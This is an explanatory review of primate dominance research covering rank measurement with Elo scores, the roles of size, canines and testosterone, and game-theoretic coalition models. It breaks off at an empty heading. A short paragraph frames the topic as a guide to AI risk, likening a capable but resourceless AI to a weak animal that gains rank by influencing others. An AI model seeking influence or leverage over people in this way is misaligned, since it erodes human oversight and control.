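# Social intelligence and physical power in primate hierarchies, and what they suggest about AI influence

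## What is rank in a primate group, and how is it measured?

Most monkeys and apes live in groups, and in most of those groups some animals regularly give way to others. A baboon leaves a feeding spot when another walks up. A young male chimpanzee greets an older one with a run of panting grunts and then keeps out of the way. Biologists have recorded such encounters for decades and use them to rank the animals in each group, from the one that everyone yields to down to the one that yields to everyone. Physical strength explains only part of this order, since in many groups some animals outrank others that could beat them in a fight. Long field studies, experiments on captive groups and mathematical models provide evidence on how much rank depends on strength, how much it depends on allies, kin and deception, and whether any animals gain rank over stronger rivals through intelligence.

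Dominance is a relation between two animals in which one regularly yields to the other. Newton-Fisher (2017) points out in *Modeling Social Dominance* that dominance strictly belongs to the pair, not to either animal, so a macaque that dominates one neighbour may be subordinate to another. The pairwise relations in a group usually add up to an order, the hierarchy, and an animal's place in that order is its rank. The alpha is the animal at the top of a group's hierarchy, or of one sex's hierarchy. In the chimpanzee community studied in *Vocal Recruitment for Joint Travel in Wild Chimpanzees*, for instance, every adult male was dominant over every adult female, including the alpha female.

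Fighting ability, which biologists often call resource-holding power, is how likely an animal is to win alone, given its size, muscle, teeth, health and age. A healthy male chimpanzee in his twenties has more of it than an old one with worn canines. Even when two animals compete on their own, motivation also affects who wins, as Altschul (2024) notes in *Whither dominance*. A very hungry animal may keep a fruit that a stronger but well-fed rival does not much want.

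A coalition is two or more animals acting together against another in a single conflict. *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* counted a coalition whenever two or three males together displayed at, chased or attacked one or more other males. An alliance is a lasting partnership whose members repeatedly form coalitions, such as that between a male bonobo and the mother who backs him in his conflicts. A social bond is a stable relationship that researchers measure by time spent together and by grooming, in which one animal picks through another's fur. *Group-level cooperation in chimpanzees is shaped by strong social ties* gave a pair the full score only if each animal was the other's favourite grooming partner. Two animals can have a strong bond without being allies, because they may never fight side by side.

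### Who yields to whom

Observers can usually tell which animal is dominant without seeing a fight. They often rely on one animal retreating when another approaches, or on "supplants", in which the approaching animal takes the place the other left. In *Ranking Network of a Captive Rhesus Macaque Society*, a threat counted as a win if the threatened monkey ran away. For the female olive baboons in *To grunt or not to grunt*, researchers pooled supplants with threats, chases, attacks and submission. The resulting scores correctly predicted 92% of outcomes in one group and 82% in another, which suggests that these relations are fairly regular.

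Chimpanzees have a clearer signal of rank, the pant-grunt, which only the subordinate of a pair gives to the dominant. A single call therefore shows which of the two ranks higher, without a threat or fight. Much of the best evidence comes from Gombe National Park in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall began the first long-term study of wild chimpanzees in 1960. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* (Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues, 2023) ranked the males there using 6,153 pant-grunts that observers recorded between 1978 and 2015.

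Pant-grunts identify an established alpha very well but give much less information about two rivals of nearly equal standing. Closely matched males rarely pant-grunt to each other, and males who are contesting rank may withhold the call, which keeps their relation ambiguous. Newton-Fisher recorded 1,001 pant-grunt exchanges in under a year among 14 adult and adolescent males in the Budongo Forest of Uganda. A single male received 539 of them, and Newton-Fisher heard none in 25 of the 91 possible pairs.

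The choice of which behaviour to measure can also change the resulting hierarchy. Smit (2024), in *Hierarchies inferred from different agonistic behaviours are not always comparable*, warns that researchers have focused more on ranking techniques than on what the interactions mean to the animals.

All these measures record which animal gives way, not which is stronger. A chimpanzee may pant-grunt to a male it could beat, perhaps because that male's ally is sitting nearby. Because observers define rank by who gives way, they can measure fighting ability separately and see how closely the two match. If they defined rank by who would win a fair fight, a weaker animal could never outrank a stronger one.

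### From encounters to scores

Many primatologists use a method that Arpad Elo devised for chess players to calculate ranks from thousands of encounters. Every animal starts with the same rating, often 1,000. After each encounter, the winner gains points and the loser drops by the same number, and the change is larger when the result was less likely. Neumann, Duboscq and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing dominance hierarchies*, recommended the method for studies of animal behaviour because it takes into account the order in which encounters happen. Researchers can therefore calculate ranks for any date instead of pooling months of data, which could hide a takeover during that period.

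Suppose two macaques have ratings of 1,100 and 900. The usual formula for the higher-rated animal's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap between the ratings. Here d is 200, so the chance is about 76%. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* gives the same figure for a chess player with a 200-point lead. The researcher chooses a step size, k, which is the most that one encounter can change a rating. In this example, k is 100.

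- If the higher-rated macaque wins, as it usually will, it gains 100 × (1 − 0.76), or 24 points, and the other loses 24.
- If the lower-rated macaque wins, it gains 100 × 0.76, or 76 points. The ratings become 1,024 and 976.

The upset narrows the gap to 48 points and lowers the higher-rated animal's chance of winning the next encounter to about 57%. If it lost again, their order would reverse.

Foerster, Franz and colleagues (2016), in *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status*, adapted this for Gombe. They used a steeper curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.01d)), on which a 200-point gap means an 88% chance of winning rather than 76%, so rating gaps from different studies can't be compared directly. They chose the step size, k, that made the recorded outcomes most probable. For males it was 137, and the higher-rated male won about 95% of encounters. For females k was effectively zero.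 Females beat a superior in about one encounter in ten, but these wins never led to a lasting reversal, and a female rose mainly because those above her died or left. Nearly all the wins in these data are pant-grunts received, though the female data also include some aggressive encounters with a clear winner.

Raw ratings mean little by themselves, so the Gombe researchers convert them to a scale from 0 to 1. For each animal, they add up its chances of winning against each of the others and divide by the number of others. Foerster and colleagues illustrate the sum with a group of three. The lowest animal, gamma, has a 0.4 chance against beta and a 0.1 chance against alpha. The sum, 0.5, is the number of animals gamma can expect to dominate, and dividing it by two gives a score of 0.25. On the Gombe curve, those two chances also imply that beta has a one in seven chance against alpha, so beta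 scores about 0.37 and alpha about 0.88.

A simpler conversion sets the lowest rating to 0 and the highest to 1 and spaces the rest between them. *Optimized Elo Rating Method for Obtaining Dominance Ranks* (Feldblum, Foerster and Franz, 2024), the manual for the Gombe software, includes both conversions but encourages using the summed chances, because they keep differences that the simpler scale can lose. In the group of three, the simpler scale puts gamma at 0 whether gamma loses to beta six times in ten or every time.

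Elo scores lag behind events. When a strange male joined a group of crested macaques that Neumann and colleagues were watching, he probably became alpha on arrival, but he lost his first recorded encounter and his rating took 13 days and eight encounters to reach the top. The standard method also gives a threat the same weight as a serious attack. Newton-Fisher tried to correct this by setting k at 50 for a threat made from a distance, 200 for a charge at a particular opponent and 375 for a long or seriously injurious attack, though he admitted that the exact values were somewhat arbitrary. These weaknesses matter little for telling the top of a settled hierarchy from the bottom, but they matter a good deal for claims about exactly when and how one animal overtook another.

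### Who has relatives at hand

Relatives are the most obvious allies, and whether an animal has any nearby depends on which sex leaves the group at maturity. In chimpanzees and bonobos, males stay where they were born and most females move to another community. In macaques, and in the savanna baboons that supply much of the field evidence, females stay and young males join other groups.

Male chimpanzees may grow up beside brothers, and female macaques live among their mothers, sisters and aunts, but female chimpanzees and male macaques usually move to a new group as strangers. Wilson (2021), in *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, describes how this pattern explained why early fieldworkers saw male chimpanzees cooperating with male kin while the females who had moved became more isolated. Some females at Gombe never leave the group they were born in,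 and Foerster and colleagues found that those whose mothers were still alive entered the female hierarchy at a higher rank than immigrants or orphans did. Support from the mother is a likely reason, although daughters who stay may also eat better because they know where the food is.

Female bonobos also leave the group they were born in, but they form coalitions with unrelated females and dominate males, so having kin nearby is not the only factor.

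### What "winning status" can mean

When people say an animal has won status, they may mean that it holds high rank, that it gets more food and matings, or that it influences what others do. These often go together, but not always.

Rank only partly predicts how many offspring a primate has. High-ranking female chimpanzees at Gombe reproduce faster, and in several communities high-ranking males sire more than their share of offspring. But Weiss and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that lower-ranking males also sire more if they bond with the alpha and support him in conflicts, or if they build a large network of bonds with other subordinates. The alpha's advantage also varies widely. In wild crested macaques, the alpha's share of the year's offspring has ranged from 29% to 100%, depending on the group and the year.

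The steepness of a hierarchy is how sharply the ability to win contests falls from one rank to the next. In a steep hierarchy the higher-ranking animal nearly always wins, while in a shallow one upsets are common. Huang, Arlet and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*, tested whether rank brings greater benefits in steeper hierarchies, and found that steepness did not predict how strongly rank and benefits were correlated. They used 153 correlations from 64 groups of 27 species, each between rank and a single benefit (fertility, infant survival, mating or feeding) within one group. They measured steepness in four ways, and adding it improved none of their eight statistical models. The result was the same when they kept only the 99 correlations from groups with a clearly linear order.

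Huang and colleagues found that high rank does not reliably bring greater benefits in groups where dominants win more consistently, though it could still bring some benefit in every group. Macaques make up a large part of the sample, and 112 of the 153 data points concern mating or feeding, which are only indirect guides to how many young an animal leaves. Huang and colleagues suggest that steepness matters so little because subordinates can get around a dominant animal by feeding somewhere else, grooming a superior in exchange for access, or forming coalitions. That explanation is speculative, but it fits what fieldworkers see.

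Steering others is harder to measure, and researchers have mostly studied it through group travel. Altschul reports that the highest-ranking male chimpanzees are more likely than others to lead movements and patrols, often for their own benefit. An alpha may lead the group to a concentrated patch of food that he can monopolise, when the others would eat better at a scattered one. In bonobos, high-ranking males also tend to set the direction, but so do older females, presumably because they know more about where to go. If so, some influence comes from knowledge rather than the power to make others yield.

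People who study AI risk ask about these hierarchies because an AI system could reason better than people but have no money, body or legal standing. Such a system would start out rather like a physically weak animal in a group, able to rely only on its ability to influence others.

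## How far does physical strength decide rank?

If strength alone decided rank, an animal would rise in rank as it grew, peak in its physical prime and fall as its muscles and teeth failed. Male chimpanzees at Gombe roughly follow this pattern. Young males rise by successfully challenging higher-ranking males, reach their highest rank at about 21, and fall when younger males challenge them. Females in the same community rise in a different way.

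### Contests and queues at Gombe

Foerster and colleagues reconstructed the rank histories of 22 males from 2,741 encounters between 1978 and 2011, and those of 44 females from 1,015 encounters between 1969 and 2013. Males often overtook one another, while females typically entered the lower half of the adult hierarchy and ranked much higher by the time they died or left. Foerster and colleagues call the female pattern a queue because females moved up as others dropped out. The queue is loose, since in 69% of entries the newcomer started above at least one resident.

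The female data are sparse, with an average of 46 encounters per female against 249 per male, so the analysis might have missed real rank reversals among females. Foerster and colleagues checked this by randomly cutting the male data to the female level 100 times and refitting their model each time. The step size k for males stayed between 115 and 187, far above the females' near-zero value. If females had been changing rank as males do, the method would very probably have detected it.

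Current strength can't easily explain a queue for rank. An ageing female is unlikely to be stronger than every female who joined after her, yet she keeps her place above them. High-ranking females at Gombe use better feeding areas, which may help her a little.

The male curve looks much more like an effect of strength, but it doesn't include any measurement of strength. A male of 21 is near his physical peak, and he has also had several years among the adult males to find allies, practise fighting and learn which rivals support each other. His later decline is somewhat better evidence for strength, since an old male presumably keeps his experience while his body weakens, though his allies grow old and die too. The high value of k for males means that a male's recent results help to predict his next ones, but that would be true whether he had grown stronger, gained a partner or become bolder.

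### Weight, hormones and teeth

In *Influence of Ecological and Social Factors on Body Mass of Wild Chimpanzees*, Pusey, Oehlert and colleagues (2005) analysed 1,286 weights from 31 male and 26 female chimpanzees at Gombe over 33 years. The median adult male weighed 39 kg and the median adult female 31.3 kg. Heavier females tended to rank higher, but weight and rank were not significantly correlated among males, even though males fight for rank while females queue for it.

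For females, the most likely explanation is that rank affects weight at least as much as weight affects rank, because high-ranking females get the better feeding areas. The male result is harder to interpret. Male chimpanzees do differ in size. *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations Confirm a High Prevalence of Overweight Individuals* gives a range of 32 to 60 kg for wild males, although that range covers several subspecies. But weight includes fat as well as muscle, and a heavy male may be slow or unfit. With only 31 males, some of them juveniles, the study could also have missed a modest effect of size. The result does count against the idea that the heaviest male usually wins, and some notably small males have become alpha.

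*The costs of dominance* (Muehlenbein and Watts, 2010) found, by contrast, that higher-ranking males had more testosterone, even after an adjustment for age. The study used 67 faecal samples collected over three months in 2002 from 22 adult males at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park. If rank and testosterone were unrelated, a relationship that strong would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Testosterone builds muscle and can make an animal already inclined to attack more likely to do so, but it can also rise as a result of success. In men, it climbs before a competition, keeps rising in winners and may fall in losers. No major rank challenges occurred at Ngogo during the sampling, so the study couldn't show whether the hormone or the rank changed first.

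Among the same males, high-ranking ones also joined in more coalitionary attacks than low-ranking ones, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also received more grooming, with a correlation of 0.63. A researcher who measured only coalitions or only hormones in this group might have concluded that rank depends on allies in the first case and on physique in the second.

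Male baboons have long upper canines, which they show in threats and use in fights that are occasionally fatal. Galbany, Tung and colleagues (2015), in *Canine Length in Wild Male Baboons*, measured these teeth in 80 males that researchers had briefly sedated at Amboseli in Kenya. Canines were longest at around eight or nine years old and then wore down, and age accounted for about 41% of the variation in length among the 63 adults that lived on wild food. Males also reach high rank in early adulthood, so to control for age, Galbany and colleagues compared each male's rank with how much longer or shorter his canine was than expected for his age.

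Galbany and colleagues found that canine length for age explained only about 0.1% of the variation in rank across all 63 males. Among the 47 males in the top eight ranks, it explained about 9%, and a canine one centimetre longer than expected went with a rank about 1.6 places higher, though this result only just reached statistical significance. They analysed the top ranks separately because males below rank eight rarely sire offspring, but choosing animals by rank in a study of what predicts rank makes the result less secure. The alphas' canines ranged from 2.5 to 3.6 cm, compared with an adult average of 2.75 cm, so a male could reach the top with canines of ordinary length.

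These figures probably understate the value of good teeth. Old baboons may lose fights partly because their canines have worn down, and adjusting for age removes that part of the effect. Length is also an incomplete measure, since a short canine can still be sharp. Galbany and colleagues describe earlier work on a breeding colony of mandrills, large relatives of baboons, in which only males with canines above a certain length fathered offspring. That pattern is stronger, but it concerns breeding rather than rank.

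### The gorilla comparison

The best evidence that size affects rank comes from mountain gorillas in Rwanda. Many of their groups contain several adult males, one of whom dominates the rest. Wright, Galbany and colleagues (2019), in *Male body size, dominance rank and strategic use of aggression*, measured males from photographs. They projected two parallel laser beams a known distance apart onto each animal to give the picture a scale. They then combined back breadth and the height of the crest on top of the head, which may reflect jaw muscle size, into a single score.

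The alpha had the highest score in six of the seven groups with more than one male. The higher-scoring male ranked higher in 28 of the 38 pairs of males living in the same group (74%), compared with about 19 expected by chance. The relationship hardly changed when Wright and colleagues left out ten males who might still have been growing. Body length had no clear relationship with rank, which makes sense if contests depend on bulk and muscle rather than skeletal length.

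Males seldom used their size in actual fights. Of 774 aggressive interactions between males, 82% involved no physical contact, only displays such as chest-beating, screaming or smashing plants. Larger males were aggressive more often, mostly toward males much smaller than themselves. A smaller male who retreats from such a display avoids a fight he would probably lose.

Bigger alphas also kept their position longer. Among ten completed reigns, a score one standard deviation higher went with a reign 76% longer. That is a small sample, and the researchers may have measured some males after years at the top, because the reigns fell between 1995 and 2017 but the photographs were taken between 2014 and 2016. Wright and colleagues note that males may bulk up when they become alpha and shrink when they lose the position, as male mandrills seem to. Even so, a male who was much smaller than his rivals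 rarely outranked them, a pattern that the chimpanzee and baboon measurements can't establish.

A year later, much the same team used the laser method to measure the back breadth and body length of 34 adult females in the same population (Wright, Galbany and colleagues, 2020, *Dominance rank but not body size influences female reproductive success*). Neither measurement clearly predicted rank. Adding both to a model of rank improved its fit by an amount that chance alone would match or exceed about 36% of the time. Females one standard deviation higher in rank did, however, have intervals between births that were 2.6 months shorter.

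The female study does not rule out a role for strength. It did not measure weight or physical condition, and females varied less in back breadth than males did, so size could explain less of the difference in rank. But if strength largely decided female rank, it would be strange for neither measurement to show it. Age and time in the group probably matter more, as they seem to for female chimpanzees. Females also rarely fight, so a large newcomer may never test whether she could beat a smaller female who outranks her.

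### Why the causes are hard to separate

A prime-age male tends to be strong, experienced and well connected, so researchers who compare him with an adolescent can't tell which of these advantages gave him the higher rank. Adjusting for age only partly solves this. It removes some of the effect of strength, because strength changes with age, and it can't separate the effects of strength and allies when two males of the same age differ in both.

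Rank also produces strength. In *How feedback and feed-forward mechanisms link determinants of social dominance*, Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues describe a loop in which a dominant animal gets better food, grows larger or stays in better condition, and so wins more contests. Food made a large difference among the Amboseli baboons, where a few males fed partly on refuse from a tourist lodge. At six years old, these males had a predicted canine length of 2.19 cm, compared with 0.47 cm for males living on wild food. The well-fed males' canines started growing earlier but grew no faster. A meerkat, a small African mongoose, has a new growth spurt when it becomes the dominant breeder, and the spurt is larger when the next-biggest rival of its sex is close to it in size. A researcher who measured the meerkat only after this spurt might wrongly conclude that it became dominant because it was large.

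Family circumstances affect strength too. *Maternal effects on offspring growth indicate post-weaning juvenile dependence in chimpanzees* used creatinine, a waste product, to estimate the muscle mass of weaned chimpanzees aged 4 to 15. Across 1,318 urine samples, orphans had less muscle than young chimpanzees whose mothers were alive. An orphan may therefore reach adulthood weaker and without its mother's support, and either could explain a low rank.

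Winner and loser effects can also influence rank. Winning a contest makes an animal more likely to win its next one, even against a different opponent, and losing makes it less likely to win. Suppose two baboons are equally strong, but whichever wins a contest has a 70% chance of winning the next. One of them will then win the first five contests in a row about 24% of the time, compared with 6% if each contest were a coin toss. An observer would naturally assume that the winner was stronger.

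Most of the evidence for these effects comes from captive animals, and a single win usually matters for only minutes or hours. *Self-organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population* (Franz, McLean and colleagues, 2015) found them in wild male baboons at Amboseli as well, in a record that Dehnen and colleagues put at more than 15,000 encounters over 15 years. Past wins and losses influenced yellow baboons more than they influenced hybrids with ancestry from a neighbouring species. Differences between the males themselves still strongly influenced who won. Winning therefore seems to amplify an advantage a male already has, and sometimes perhaps a lucky result, without making strength irrelevant.

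Animals that know each other also remember particular opponents. A subordinate that lost to a neighbour last year may simply move away when it approaches, so neither learns which of them is now stronger. Their ranks can then reflect how strong they were when one first beat the other.

### Study designs that can separate them

Dehnen and colleagues argue that only experiments or staged contests can establish that a physical trait causes high rank. Experiments on fish show how to separate the effect of size from that of past wins. An experimenter first sets a fish against a much larger or much smaller opponent, so that size determines the result, and then against one of its own size. Because the second pair are the same size, a previous winner's advantage must come from having won. In Amazon mollies, a small freshwater fish, repeated wins or losses early in life still affected rank 20 weeks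 later. To test the effect of size instead, the experimenter would pair strangers of different sizes that have similar records of wins and losses, with no companions nearby.

Researchers can't reasonably stage fights between wild apes, but they can sometimes control how a captive group forms. *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure* describes an experiment that introduced female rhesus macaques one by one into new groups and calculated ranks only from encounters after the last had joined. The study was about immunity, but a similar experiment could test the effect of strength if researchers weighed every female beforehand and randomized the order of entry. Order of arrival would matter more than size if early arrivals ranked highest whatever their weight, while size would matter more if heavy females rose in rank no matter when they entered.

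In the wild, the most useful step would be to measure the same animals repeatedly, before and after they change rank, which the laser method allows without capturing them. If future alphas are already broader than their rivals a year before a takeover, size probably helped them win. If they broaden only afterwards, their size is a result of rank. Researchers would also need to record each male's allies over the same period, or they could attribute a rise in rank to strength when a new alliance caused it.

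Injuries offer another test of how much strength matters. About 28% of the adult baboons at Amboseli had at least one broken or blunt upper canine. A break can suddenly weaken a male's weapons while his age and partners stay the same, so a fall in rank soon afterwards would be good evidence that the teeth mattered. It would be much weaker evidence if he broke the tooth in the fight that cost him his rank.

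### When strength should matter most

Strength should matter most when two animals meet alone, because an ally can affect a contest just by being close enough to join it. In spotted hyenas, which live in large clans, the animal with more potential supporters nearby usually wins. Male chimpanzees often travel in small parties and can go a long time without meeting, so a male with powerful allies may sometimes face a stronger rival without them.

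Strength should also matter more between strangers, who have no earlier contests to go by. Dehnen and colleagues cite a study of young barnacle geese in which size and weight decided which of two unfamiliar goslings became dominant, while familiar pairs usually kept to their existing order. Male baboons and macaques are in a similar position when they leave home and join a new group, where they have no established partners and the residents have never tested them. The crested macaque who probably became alpha on the day he arrived could not have relied on old friends in the group, although one case can't show that he won his rank through strength.

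Large differences in size also make the outcome easier to predict. In domestic pigs, size has more influence on who wins when the animals in a group vary more in size. Among the familiar goslings, an established order changed only when the gap in size or weight became very large. Even a large gap is not always decisive. Female bonobos dominate males bigger than themselves, though they often do so by acting together.

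Male mountain gorillas meet some of these conditions. They differ visibly in size, and each group has few of them. The seven groups had three males on average, and some had only two. In a group with two males, the weaker one has no third male to recruit against the stronger one.

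## When can two weaker animals beat a stronger one?

When a third animal is present, the result of a contest can depend on which side it joins. Suppose three male chimpanzees have fighting strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the strengths of animals fighting together add up, and the side with the larger total always wins. The strongest male beats either of the others one-on-one, but any two males together beat the third. The two weaker males have a combined strength of 5 against the strongest male's 4, the strongest and weakest have 6 against 3, and the strongest and middle males have 7 against 2.

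A power index measures how often a player's support turns a losing side into a winning one. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised the best-known index for voting bodies. The three males could join a side in six different orders, and each male's index is the share of those orders in which he makes the side strong enough to win. The second male to join always does this, because no male can beat the other two alone and any pair can beat the third. Each male comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third, and the strongest male has no more bargaining power than the others.

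If his strength rises from 4 to 6, he beats the other two together by 6 to 5. Any side he joins wins, so his index is 1 and theirs is 0. The other males are as strong as before, but he no longer needs either of them. His index is still one third at a strength of 4.9 but jumps to 1 just above 5.

Psychologists have given people much the same problem. Preston had three people race tokens with power values of 4, 3 and 2 along a path. Each player moved the number on a die multiplied by their token's value, and two players who formed an alliance could both use the sum of their values. According to De Young, a common explanation of how people choose partners in such games is that they soon realise any pair will win, so they treat all three players as equals.

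### Do strengths add up?

Two animals that attack at different moments, or get in each other's way, may be less effective than their combined strength suggests. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara, 2024) accounts for this by multiplying the partners' total strength by a synergy coefficient, s. Males of strength 3 and 2 beat a male of strength 4 only if s is above 0.8, so they fail if poor coordination reduces their combined strength by more than a fifth. If they coordinate well enough to raise s above 1.2, they could beat even a male of strength 6.

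Ihara also drops the rule that the stronger side always wins and makes each side's chance of winning proportional to its strength. The middle male then has a 3 in 7 chance (43%) of beating the strongest male on his own, and a 5 in 9 chance (56%) with the weakest male's help. If s falls below 0.6, he does better without help.

It is hard to test whether strengths add up, because fighting ability has no natural unit. In *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates*, a study of crested macaques, Neumann, Kulik and colleagues (2022) used Elo scores instead. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared the partners' total with the target's score. This is a reasonable way to rank coalitions from weak to strong, but it implies that the lowest-ranking male, who scores 0, adds nothing to any coalition. Elo scores may also already reflect help from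 allies.

Bissonnette, de Vries and van Schaik (2009), in *Coalitions in male Barbary macaques, Macaca sylvanus*, estimated each male's competitive ability and examined 90 attacks by two males on one. The difference between the pair's combined strength and the target's could account for up to 78.6% of the outcomes. If that figure is the share of outcomes correctly predicted, it is only slightly better than always predicting a win for the pair, since 72.2% of the attacks succeeded. Targets counterattacked more often when the difference was small, which is better evidence that combined strength matters. Noë and Sluijter (1995), in *Which adult male savanna baboons form coalitions*, also concluded, from three groups of baboons, that the partners' fighting ability relative to their opponent's was the key factor in which males formed coalitions.

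### Being able to win and having something to gain

Two males who can beat a third may still have no reason to do it. *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males* (Pandit and van Schaik, 2003) addresses both whether a coalition can win and whether its members would benefit. *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males* (van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel, 2004) extends that model to coalitions that change rank. In the extended model, a coalition should form only if it is both feasible, meaning its combined strength exceeds the target's, and profitable, meaning each member's gain outweighs his risk of injury, energy use and stress from the attack.

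The males in the model compete to sire a fixed number of offspring, so one male's gain is another's loss. The alpha takes as many matings as he can monopolise, the next male takes what he can of the rest, and so on down the ranks. Each male's share is smaller than that of the male just above him by the same proportion, called b here, which is between 0 and 1. If b is 0.3, each male sires 30% fewer offspring than the male just above him. When many females are fertile at once, no male can guard them all, and b is low.

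If r stands for 1 − b, the males' shares are in the proportions 1, r, r² and so on. Suppose the strengths of three males follow the same pattern. The lower two together beat the alpha if r + r² is greater than 1, which happens when r exceeds (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. If each male is 70% as strong as the one above, the lower two have a combined strength of 0.7 + 0.49 = 1.19 times the alpha's and win, but at 60% they have only 0.96 times his strength and lose.

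The model adds up shares of offspring rather than strengths, because paternity tests can measure those shares, while fighting ability is very hard to measure. It also subtracts any losses from forming the coalition. With three males and no such losses, a coalition of the lower two is feasible if b is below 0.38 (r above 0.62). Larger coalitions are feasible in steeper hierarchies. Three allies need an r of only about 0.54, and the threshold approaches 0.5 as more join, so no all-up coalition is feasible in the model when b is 0.5 or more.

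The table shows an example with three males, in which the lower two would each move up one rank. Costs are per male, in percentage points of the group's offspring.

| b | Shares of offspring, by rank | Combined share of the lower two | Highest cost at which they can win | Highest cost worth paying for the lowest male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37%, 33%, 30% | 63% | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 46%, 32%, 22% | 54% | 4.3 | 9.6 |
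| 0.5 | 57%, 29%, 14% | 43% | they cannot win | 14.3 |

When b is 0.1, the lower two win easily but gain little from a higher rank. When b is 0.5, they would gain a lot but can't win. The model therefore predicts that weaker males will overthrow an alpha mainly when his advantage is moderate.

Using offspring in place of strength is probably the model's weakest assumption. An alpha who is only slightly stronger than his rivals may still guard nearly every fertile female, so his share of offspring can be far larger than his share of strength. The model would then predict that two challengers would lose even when they could beat him. Pandit and van Schaik justified the assumption by arguing that males with more at stake fight harder. Van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel dropped that argument in a later chapter, *Toward a general model for male-male coalitions in primate groups*, because the target's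 motivation may cancel out the challengers'. They also called simple addition inadequate, since coalitions occurred at higher values of b than the model allowed. At least four of the seven successful challenges to high-ranking males that they found in the literature came from groups with an estimated b above one half.

### All-up, bridging and all-down coalitions

A coalition is all-up if every member ranks below the target, all-down if every member ranks above it, and bridging if some rank above and some below. In the model, only all-up coalitions are difficult to win, because the other two types include at least one male who could beat the target alone. This assumes that rank follows individual fighting ability, but a male who holds his rank only through an ally's support may not be able to beat lower-ranking males alone.

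An all-up coalition can change its members' ranks, as in the table, or it can just spread matings more evenly. For example, several middle-ranking baboons may drive the alpha away from a fertile female without taking his rank. Pandit and van Schaik call this a levelling coalition, and expect it where b is low and high rank brings little extra benefit. When they checked every possible coalition in a group of 11 males, ignoring costs, the most common size was six. Real levelling coalitions among East African baboons average just over two members.

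Real coalitions might be smaller than predicted because larger ones are harder to coordinate, as the number of pairs rises from one with two partners to 15 with six. Adding a penalty for each pair made the predicted coalitions smaller, but it also shifted membership too far toward the lowest-ranking males. Pandit and van Schaik suggest instead that suitable partners may be scarce. Most of the baboons that form these coalitions are past their prime, and a group may have only a few such males.

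In an all-up coalition, every member ranks below the target. All-up coalitions that change ranks should be small and should usually target the alpha. They should be small because adjacent ranks differ less lower in the hierarchy, so low-ranking males have little to gain from moving up one place. The alpha is a good target partly because no male outranks him. If the fourth- and fifth-ranking males attack the second, the third also stands to lose his place and may help the second defeat them. If the second and third attack the alpha, there is no male in between with the same reason to defend him.

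The higher-ranking member of a bridging coalition already outranks the target, so he doesn't benefit directly, but he may still gain if his partner is a relative. Suppose b is 0.5 in a group of three, and the alpha helps his full brother, who ranks third, to overtake the second-ranking male. The brother's share of offspring rises from 14% to 29%. Full brothers share half their genes through common descent, so the alpha's genetic benefit is equivalent to about 7 percentage points, and he gains overall if helping reduces his own share by less than that. If b is 0.1, the benefit is less than 2 points. Van Schaik and colleagues found only four clear cases of such support, and kinship was only suspected in one of them.

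In the model, all-down coalitions should be unprofitable because both partners already outrank their target and can't gain rank by beating it. They are common, though, making up between 8% and 86% of coalitions in the 19 sets of observations of male primates that Ihara collected. High-ranking males may form them to prevent later challenges from lower-ranking males, and partners may use easy targets to test whether they can rely on each other. Neumann and colleagues argue that preventing a fall in rank is itself a benefit, which the original model left out.

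### Choosing a weaker partner

A male choosing a partner has to consider his share of the winnings as well as his chance of winning. Suppose the three males of strength 4, 3 and 2 compete for a prize that the winners divide in proportion to strength. The weakest male would get 33% with the strongest as his partner but 40% with the middle male. The middle male would get 43% with the strongest and 60% with the weakest. The two weaker males therefore prefer each other, and the strongest gets nothing. Their coalition is also the weakest one that can win. This fits William Riker's 1962 prediction that rational players pool only as many resources as they need for victory, as summarised in *Coalitions in theory and reality* (Bissonnette, Perry and colleagues, 2015).

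In *Frans de Waal on the human primate*, the primatologist applies this idea, known as "strength is weakness", to chimpanzees. Instead of supporting the reigning alpha for a small reward, an old male in a zoo colony helped a younger male overthrow him. The new alpha then owed the old male his position. The example with strengths 4, 3 and 2 shows why such a debt could last. The male with strength 3 can't beat the deposed alpha alone, so he needs the old male's support for as long as his rival remains strong. The original alpha could beat either of the others alone, and needed help only if they joined forces.

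The effect also appears in people. *Strength is still a weakness in coalition formation* reproduced it in a laboratory and on two online platforms. Stronger players asked for a larger share of the payoff, which made them less attractive partners. It is less clear that chimpanzees expect to divide benefits this way.

The advantage of a weaker partner also depends on how reliably the weaker pair wins. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, the middle male has a 7 in 9 chance alongside the strongest and a 5 in 9 chance alongside the weakest. His share of the prize after a win is 3/7 with the strongest and 3/5 with the weakest, so either partnership gives him an average of one third of the prize. If losers also suffer harm, the stronger partner is better unless the weaker pair coordinates exceptionally well. In Ihara's model, if that harm equals a fifth of the prize's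 value for each losing male, s must exceed 1.6 before the middle male prefers to help the weakest, and 1.9 before the weakest prefers to help him. If partners divide the prize equally, the two weaker males never help each other in the model.

### Partners who cannot be replaced

Sometimes the stronger partner does have the advantage. Suppose three male baboons have strengths of 4, 2 and 2, and each wants help against a target of strength 5. The strongest can join either of the others and win with a combined strength of 6, but the two weaker males have a combined strength of only 4, so every winning pair must include him. His power index is two thirds, and each of the others has an index of one sixth.

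The primatologist Ronald Noë used this kind of "veto game" to explain coalitions among wild male baboons. As Bissonnette and colleagues describe it, the strongest player can claim most of the benefit by making the other two compete to be its partner. If one weaker baboon holds out for half, the strongest can turn to the other, who may settle for a third rather than get nothing. The males can't divide a single mating, so a larger share for the strongest would mean that he gets the female more often over many coalitions.

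The veto game and "strength is weakness" are compatible because bargaining power comes from being hard to replace, and strength is only one way to achieve that. Bissonnette and colleagues note that a veto player might instead have a unique skill or resource. A physically weak animal could claim a large share if no coalition could succeed without it. They also point out that such bargaining models are difficult to apply to animals because it remains unclear how animals could negotiate without language or enforce an agreement.

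### Injury, desertion and counter-coalitions

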